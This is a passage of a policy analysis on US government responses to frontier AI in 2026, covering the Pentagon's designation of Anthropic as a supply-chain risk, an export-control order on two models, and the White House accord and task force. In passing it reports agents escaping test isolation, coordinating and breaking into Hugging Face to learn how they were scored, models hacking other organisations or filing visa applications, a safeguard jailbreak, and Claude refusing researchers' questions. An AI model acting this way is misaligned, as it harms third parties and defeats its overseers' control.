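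The Pentagon bought other companies' models and ran them on its own networks, although that phrase could suggest it was going to build its own. By 1 May, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to supply its classified networks (DefenseScoop 2026, *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic*). At the end of August, the department added ChatGPT and Grok to its internal AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Both are versions adapted for military users, and 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff already use the portal, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*.

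The first effect of Anthropic's limits was that Anthropic itself was displaced. This is good evidence that a limit adopted by one company, or a few, won't move work into the state while rivals are willing to supply it. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a law binding every American developer, because the Pentagon could not then have turned to a rival.

### Why the lack of a case proves little

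A clear case of displacement would be a state programme that took up work a limit had stopped, and none of these examples is one. But the laws mostly require plans, tests and reports, and the pauses were short. A company that must publish a safety plan can still train the model, so there is no stopped work for the state to take up. People who believe in displacement and people who don't would both have predicted this outcome, so it doesn't show who is right.

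Katzke and Futerman argue that a government project to build superintelligence would be hard to hide, because it would use enormous amounts of electricity and other governments would notice where leading researchers had gone. They are probably right about a new state-run site. But a contract to train a secret model inside a commercial data centre would be much harder to spot, because the building, staff and electricity use would look the same as before.

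Testing this would require a limit on training that lasted at least a year, covered every American developer and exempted the government. No country with a leading AI company has tried this. In other fields, governments have sometimes funded work after it was restricted. After President Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, California's voters approved $3 billion for it in 2004. The federal rule did not bind them, and they wanted the research and could raise the money. But that rule limited public funding rather than companies, and California wanted cures rather than security, so the case shows only that a limit on work can lead another government to fund it.

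### Whether ordinary law lowers the pressure

Some people think limits on companies make governments less likely to take emergency control. When an ordinary statute lets officials inspect models and stop dangerous ones, they don't need to stretch a law written for wars or exports. Companies also know the rules in advance and can go to court. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a similar arrangement, in which one or more companies would develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders in many countries, stronger corporate governance and a lower risk of expropriation.

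Events in 2026 give this view some support. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, and officials controlled access to them through requests, orders and a testing scheme that companies could in theory refuse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finalized the testing framework in August but had not published it, so the public could not tell what officials were asking for. A company would also have found it hard to challenge an informal request in court. A statute would at least have specified which officials could make requests and what they could request.

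A licensing law might not have stopped officials from going further. Emergency powers remain available after such a law passes, and a regulator with inspectors in every company would know which models and machines to seize. Foreign shareholders might make a takeover more expensive, but an administration that had just cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models might also see those shareholders as a security risk. The effect of a law probably depends on what it lets officials do in a crisis. If it gives them a quick way to stop one dangerous model, subject to court review, they will have less reason to take over the company. If it only makes companies file reports, officials facing an emergency will look for stronger powers elsewhere.

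## The US government's orders against Anthropic in 2026

The US government used national security powers against an American AI developer twice in 2026, both times against Anthropic. In February and March the Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models, and excluded it from defence work when it refused. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic warns about the dangers of AI more than most of its rivals do, so both are good test cases for critics who argue that such warnings lead governments to take control of AI.

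### Two limits on military use

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts of the first dispute, most of which were uncontested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

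The limits didn't trouble the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's internal AI portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to approve Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording in every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's.

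Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what the government could learn about Americans. The Pentagon replied that laws and military policies already covered both uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

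Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. This is the Pentagon's best argument, because a commander can hardly wait for a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. It is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do, but a much weaker reason for what Hegseth did next.

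### The ultimatum and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

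The Pentagon routinely uses that act to put its orders ahead of a company's other work, and a company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime.

It is much less clear that the government can use the act to make a company remove conditions from a product. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier turn down a priority order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that the policy wasn't a regular term, because Anthropic had already rewritten it for military customers. No court had to decide, because Hegseth never carried out the threat.

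If he had done so, the government would have taken over the company's decision about what the military could do with Claude. That threat was the closest the administration came in the dispute to the critics' fourth premise, that officials respond by taking control. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since a company cannot easily be both indispensable to national security and a danger to it. They make more sense as a negotiating tactic, because carrying out either one would have harmed Anthropic.

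### The orders of 27 February

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply" if the company didn't help during that time.

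About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on work that had nothing to do with defence. Neither man cited a legal authority, as Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*.

Agencies began to obey the same day. Within a week the Treasury had removed Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended it, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had paused work that used it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that the orders, if they remained in force, could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

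Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two statutes. Congress wrote the first, Section 3252, in 2010 so the Pentagon could exclude suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage its systems. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agencies a similar power but defines the risk more broadly.

The government's whole justification under Section 3252 was a four-page memo by Michael. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation if it thought the military had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on its terms and behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later, on 4 March, he sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He would probably not have been so close to signing a contract with Anthropic if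 he really feared that it would sabotage operations.

### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's orders on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled that most of what officials had done was unlawful. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a model already running on military systems. It also conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth to tell contractors to stop dealing with the company. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.

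The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital AI in wartime. They did accept that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

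On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable judgement from Hegseth, and did not think the 2018 law required a hostile motive from the supplier. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that the model would fail troops in action, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require a hostile motive.

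Lin had looked at similar evidence and found it weak. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. On these facts, Lin's position on sabotage seems the stronger one. The appeals court was answering an easier question, whether the Pentagon could reasonably prefer not to depend on Anthropic.

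Both rulings stood in November. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a permanent injunction still blocks the Section 3252 designation and the related government-wide measures, but the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to require contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. In October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

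On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, called a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

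### Whether warnings provoked the Pentagon

The courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the designation. The majority in Washington attributed the designation to the company's refusal to accept a contract term and found no connection with its advocacy on AI safety. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive, and that the government had not shown it would have done the same without that criticism.

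Neither finding offers much support to the critics of catastrophe warnings. The statements that angered officials were about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are dangers that come from a government misusing AI. Amodei had written in January that democracies needed firm limits to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". He was not asking officials to believe that AI might escape human control, and nothing in Trump's or Hegseth's posts suggests they believed it. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only when it refused the contract.

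OpenAI's Altman signed the same 2023 statement on extinction as Amodei, yet OpenAI agreed to a contract with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. If warning of catastrophe had caused the Pentagon's anger at Anthropic, OpenAI should have faced it too. The companies differed in what they would let the military do and in how publicly they argued about it.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members fear an AI catastrophe. The company's warnings may therefore have hurt it in a way the critics do not describe. Hegseth seems to have regarded the people giving the warnings as political opponents rather than believing them, and he would also have valued their company less if he had seen them as opponents for any other reason.

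Eight months later, in November, a think tank aligned with Trump used the warnings more directly. It urged the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose to the world, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. The group did turn a company's warnings into an argument for state power over it, but it was defending an order that Hegseth had already made for other reasons. This therefore supports only the weakest of the three claims about cause, that warnings give officials a justification for what they would do anyway.

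The dispute is better evidence for the critics' fifth premise, that limits on the companies strengthen the push for state control. Anthropic adopted two limits, and the government threatened to use the law to override them. The company's beliefs about danger also contributed to its refusal to give them up, since it told the court that doing so would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But a company that held the same beliefs and gave no public warnings would probably have refused too. If Anthropic had accepted the contract and kept warning about extinction, the Pentagon would most likely have continued to buy Claude.

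### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous best model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

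Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview, which matters because a company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion. One of the institute's exercises simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The result shows that the gain in ability was real and that governments could measure it themselves. The simulated network had no defenders watching for an intruder, however, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

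American officials had direct access as well. Anthropic briefed several agencies before it let anyone outside the company use Mythos Preview, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. Lin cites news reports from the same period that the NSA and NASA were beginning to use the model and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it.

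The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting Anthropic's most powerful model while the Pentagon was defending its decision to exclude the company. The D.C. Circuit had just left one of the designations in force. Officials who had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in February wanted its model in April because of what the model could do. This is strong evidence for the rival explanation that governments get involved in AI because of its capabilities.

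### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two more models on 9 June, according to DW. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offered it mostly to organizations it had vetted. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

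The government used export law, which normally concerns goods crossing a border. A company that wants to sell a sensitive product abroad may need a licence from the Commerce Department, which considers the product, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's most powerful AI chips in August 2022.

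Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An American laboratory may therefore need a licence before showing a design to one of its own foreign engineers. The rule usually exempts permanent residents and refugees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions no such exemption.

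These rules did not clearly cover a chatbot, because someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer while the model stays on the company's computers. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had advised companies that selling computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Anthropic would have struggled to win a quick court challenge, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the law that companies usually use to sue agencies.

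CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. The order applied to foreigners, but *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* explains that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because it had no practical way to restrict only foreigners. Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through other companies' software, and it had to comply at once.

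### The jailbreak and Anthropic's objection

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic saw had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

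In the weeks before the release, the company had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, Britain's institute and private groups. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, but Anthropic had said at the launch that someone probably would eventually. It had planned to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to develop and to catch people who used them, and it kept customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

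Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying this standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

The government said much less. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The description of the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had reason to make it sound minor. Officials may have worried less about the few flaws in the demonstration than about what else the same jailbreak could unlock in a model with abilities like Mythos Preview's. That worry would have been reasonable, but it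 doesn't explain why they gave the company nothing in writing to answer.

Access returned at the end of June, after about 18 days. Officials would probably not have relented so soon if they had concluded that no private company should hold such a model. But they still cared who used the most capable systems, and by mid-July they were deciding which companies could have new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

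### Warning or capability

Critics of the warnings have a stronger case with the June order than with the events of February. In April, Anthropic had said that a model of this kind was too dangerous for general release. Just over nine weeks later, the government restricted the model's successors on national security grounds because of the danger Anthropic had described. The order had no known parallel in export law.

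This case is weakened by the fact that officials didn't need to take Anthropic's word for what Mythos Preview could do. Britain's institute had measured the model's abilities independently, and American agencies had been using it since April. Trump's order of 2 June, ten days before the directive, had already told agencies to measure the hacking abilities of frontier models from any developer. Within weeks the administration had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had not withheld a model that spring as publicly as Anthropic had, so officials seem to have been responding to what these systems could do, regardless of who made them.

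Capability does not fully explain the letter, though. If Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, the jailbreak alone gave officials no reason to single out Fable 5. Fable 5 differed in being closely related to the models that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release freely. The company's reputation for danger may have made officials quicker to act on a thin report. The February quarrel may have too, but a different department sent this letter, and relations with the White House had improved by then.

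A developer's published test results both demonstrate a model's capabilities and warn about them, so the warning is hard to separate from the capability. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April without saying what it could do, officials would have learned of its abilities from security researchers or victims, and would probably have reacted more harshly than they did in June. If the company had kept quiet and released nothing, officials might have learned later, but it would have had no product to sell. Silence would have prevented the June order only if officials had remained unaware of what the model could do. They would have been unlikely to remain unaware for long, and their ignorance would have been undesirable in the meantime.

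Anthropic's warnings therefore probably affected the timing of the order and perhaps the choice of target. This fits the second claim about cause, that warnings speed up a change that would happen anyway. Even this conclusion is an inference, because the government gave so few reasons for the order.

### What the government controlled

Neither case was a takeover, if that means the government deciding what a company trains, who may use its models and when it releases them. Hegseth's designation left all three decisions with Anthropic. The government mostly refused to buy from the company, which it may do for almost any reason. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further, because it would have let a cabinet secretary decide whom thousands of private companies could trade with. It had no legal basis, and Lin blocked it within a month.

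In June the government did make one of those decisions. For about 18 days it determined who could use two of the world's most advanced models, and in practice nobody could. It did not acquire the models, direct Anthropic's research or use the company's staff. The order limited the use of the models, which is not the kind of control that the critics' fourth premise predicts. It resembled the power to block unsafe models that Anthropic itself supports, but without the statute, the published reasons or the ready access to a court.

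The September ruling may matter more in the long run. According to Mondaq, the majority accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company can't alter a model after delivering it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that agencies may now be able to use the 2018 law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with the government's plans. If so, developers that train their models to refuse certain tasks risk losing defence work, as do contractors who build on those models. Officials would gain influence over training without giving an order, because companies that wanted their business would have a reason to remove the refusals.

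## How Washington answered the warnings of July to December 2026

The June order against Anthropic came before the loudest warnings. In the months after it, AI systems broke into the networks of real companies during tests, and AI executives were unusually open in asking for limits on their own industry. If warnings lead a government to take control of AI, we should see it in these months. But the effect of the warnings is hard to isolate, because the accidents happened at the same time, and Trump was also facing midterm elections and holding a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping.

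### What the warners asked for

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

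This incident made the loss of control over AI much less hypothetical, though nobody had addressed it to the government as a warning. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), a run of such incidents at OpenAI, beginning with this one, strengthened existing worries in Washington. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked into other organizations.

Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of its progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Only global cooperation clearly needs governments,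 though companies that agree to slow down together might also need officials to protect them from competition law. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" is part of the same campaign for a slower pace. Members of Congress also attended a briefing, but its influence is harder to judge because it was closed to the public.

By 30 November Amodei wanted more from the state, including compulsory risk assessments and state power to block training or releases. But neither he nor OpenAI asked for a state programme to build AI, or for intelligence agencies to supervise the companies. Their requests are therefore fairly easy to compare with what they got.

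### An accord in place of a law

Trump repeatedly called the warnings about AI danger a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for raising them (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). In September, he explained his position to technology executives: "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

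He nevertheless invited nearly two dozen industry leaders to lunch on 29 September to discuss the risks, and at the end he and six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Amodei.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the four layers of control in the one-page accord. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, including for help with biological or chemical weapons and attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks the company, and an independent board committee oversees all of this.

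Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can shape what judges and regulators regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If that is right, the accord could still strengthen ordinary civil liability without a new statute.

The accord gave the people who had warned about AI a weak version of part of what they wanted. It includes audits and outside scrutiny, but the companies choose and pay for them, and no official can stop a release. Crowell & Moring contrasts the accord with the June order on testing, which it sees as a reaction to the hacking abilities of new models. The White House then "apparently went in the other direction" as calls for regulation grew. This doesn't fit the view that louder warnings bring more state control.

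### The new name

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. Its text, which Hindustan Times reprinted, praises the technology's "limitless opportunities" and does not present it as a danger. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve AI's reputation when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community.

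Arnold & Porter note that the order places no duties on private parties and sets no penalties. On 8 October Trump posted that the White House considered people who still said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he threatened no specific punishment. Agencies complied anyway. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's testing body, which began as the AI Safety Institute, took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

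One clause gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until late November, to send Trump a draft legal definition of "Super Intelligence" and any changes it would require in existing laws. Only Congress can adopt the definition. Some of the people warning about AI, and some legislators, want to ban superintelligence in the older sense, and they would need another term for it if federal law used the word for every chatbot and spam filter.

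### Talking to Beijing

After Trump's summit with Xi, the US government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two presidents agreed safety measures were necessary, according to a headline in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

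The dialogue comes closer than any other measure that autumn to treating AI as a danger both countries share, so it counts a little against the critics' third premise, that officials hear every warning as a threat to the nation. But it is a modest step. Washington and Moscow kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963, following the Cuban missile crisis. The administration also ruled out anything much stronger. Two days before the announcement, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

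### The Super Intelligence Force

In September Trump said he would create an AI force modelled on the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term. The Super Intelligence Force he announced on 4 October is instead a committee. It coordinates federal agencies "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in his words, and deals with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure on the government's behalf. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

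Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

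The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, this gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. The White House's account of the meeting said the group itself would exist for 120 days. Clayton is also responsible for developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*.

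The leaders divided the work as follows, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supervise the carrying out of the accord.
- Michael designs a system for companies to notify the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.
- Kupor leads a committee on critical infrastructure.
- Ferguson leads a committee on law enforcement and responsibility.

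The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to conduct a separate study of risks in three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who has called the fears about AI "a panic", will lead the study.

The Force has few powers of its own. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that it is not a research laboratory, so it isn't the centralized project that critics fear most. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, and both can already act against companies that break the law.

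The Super Intelligence Force's leaders have still taken a firm tone with AI companies. They said in a statement that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Congress has passed no general law requiring AI companies to report such incidents, so the leaders had no specific federal rule to back their threat. Companies may comply anyway, especially since Michael wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

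The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force with a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions and serves as the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The memorandum lists foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters as those who might misuse AI. In it, the department also asks for advice on proposals that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation".

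On 3 December, three days after Amodei called for compulsory rules and Altman and Brockman published their memo, the Force met the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how their controls would work by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. They would also "aim" for their board committees to have met by 31 January. Officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A government that wanted to justify emergency powers would be unlikely to reassure the public in this way.

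### Congress before and after the election

Congress was more receptive to the warnings. In mid-September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. But on the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress as lacking a consensus and facing a president who opposed regulation.

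The elections on 3 November shifted Congress towards the Democrats, who won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. It also finds interest in both parties in compulsory safety rules for frontier developers, kill switches and even bans on superintelligence. Sanders told McQue that he wanted such a ban.

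Trump can veto any of this. Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They may not need an override. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the subject, said he hoped the parties could agree on "addressing catastrophic risk". Sanders thinks even Trump could be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".

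Democrats spent much of November arguing about who would lead Congress's work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a special committee, and some incoming chairs resisted it to protect their own committees' authority. Such disputes are normal politics, but unusual among legislators who think the country's survival is at stake.

The strongest push for action before the new Congress meets is for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan effort to put these controls into the annual defence bill, after an espionage scandal involving Nvidia and one of its large customers. That effort would probably have gone ahead even if nobody had warned of losing control of AI.

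### Applying the four questions

The warnings in these months were mainly about losing control of AI, and the incidents provided evidence for them. Officials' statements and actions in response varied from one measure to the next.

| Measure | Reason officials gave | What changed | Likely without the warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accord, 29 September | Companies should police themselves | Promises of controls and audits, with no legal force | Probably not in this form |
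| Executive Order 14434, 29 September | The old name undersold the technology | The words that agencies use | Probably |
| Dialogue with China, 25 September | Safety measures are necessary | A channel for incidents and further talks | Possibly, because of the incidents |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | The United States must stay first | A temporary committee, with a reporting system to follow | Perhaps, but later |
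| Justice Department task force, 13 October | American leadership needs protection from misuse | Coordinated investigations and prosecutions | Probably |

The judgements in the last column are not all equally firm. The link to the warnings is weakest for the Justice Department's group, which absorbed an AI task force that the attorney general had announced in January, before any of these warnings. The link is strongest for the accord, which promises that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", almost exactly what OpenAI's agents had done in July. The companies' requests for regulation also gave Trump a reason to offer an alternative.

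None of the five measures gave an official the final say over what a company trains, who may use the model or when it comes out. Officials had already gone further by mid-July, when they were deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The testing scheme behind those decisions continued to develop. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes one part of it, a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about software flaws. But the most intrusive measures came before the loudest warnings, and officials took them in response to what the models could do.

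### Three explanations of the response

Trump called the danger a hoax and then gave an intelligence chief responsibility for AI. One explanation is that the warnings alarmed voters and legislators without persuading Trump, and he had to show before the election that somebody was dealing with the problem. In Sacks's own theory, such talk also leads to nationalization through its effect on voters. The timing fits this explanation, and so does the study's attention to "model control", which is close to the warners' main concern.

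However, voters also blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. A candidate could have run against the industry without mentioning extinction. The pressure on Trump produced an audit pledge and a committee. The warnings from executives probably added to that pressure, but nobody can say how much.

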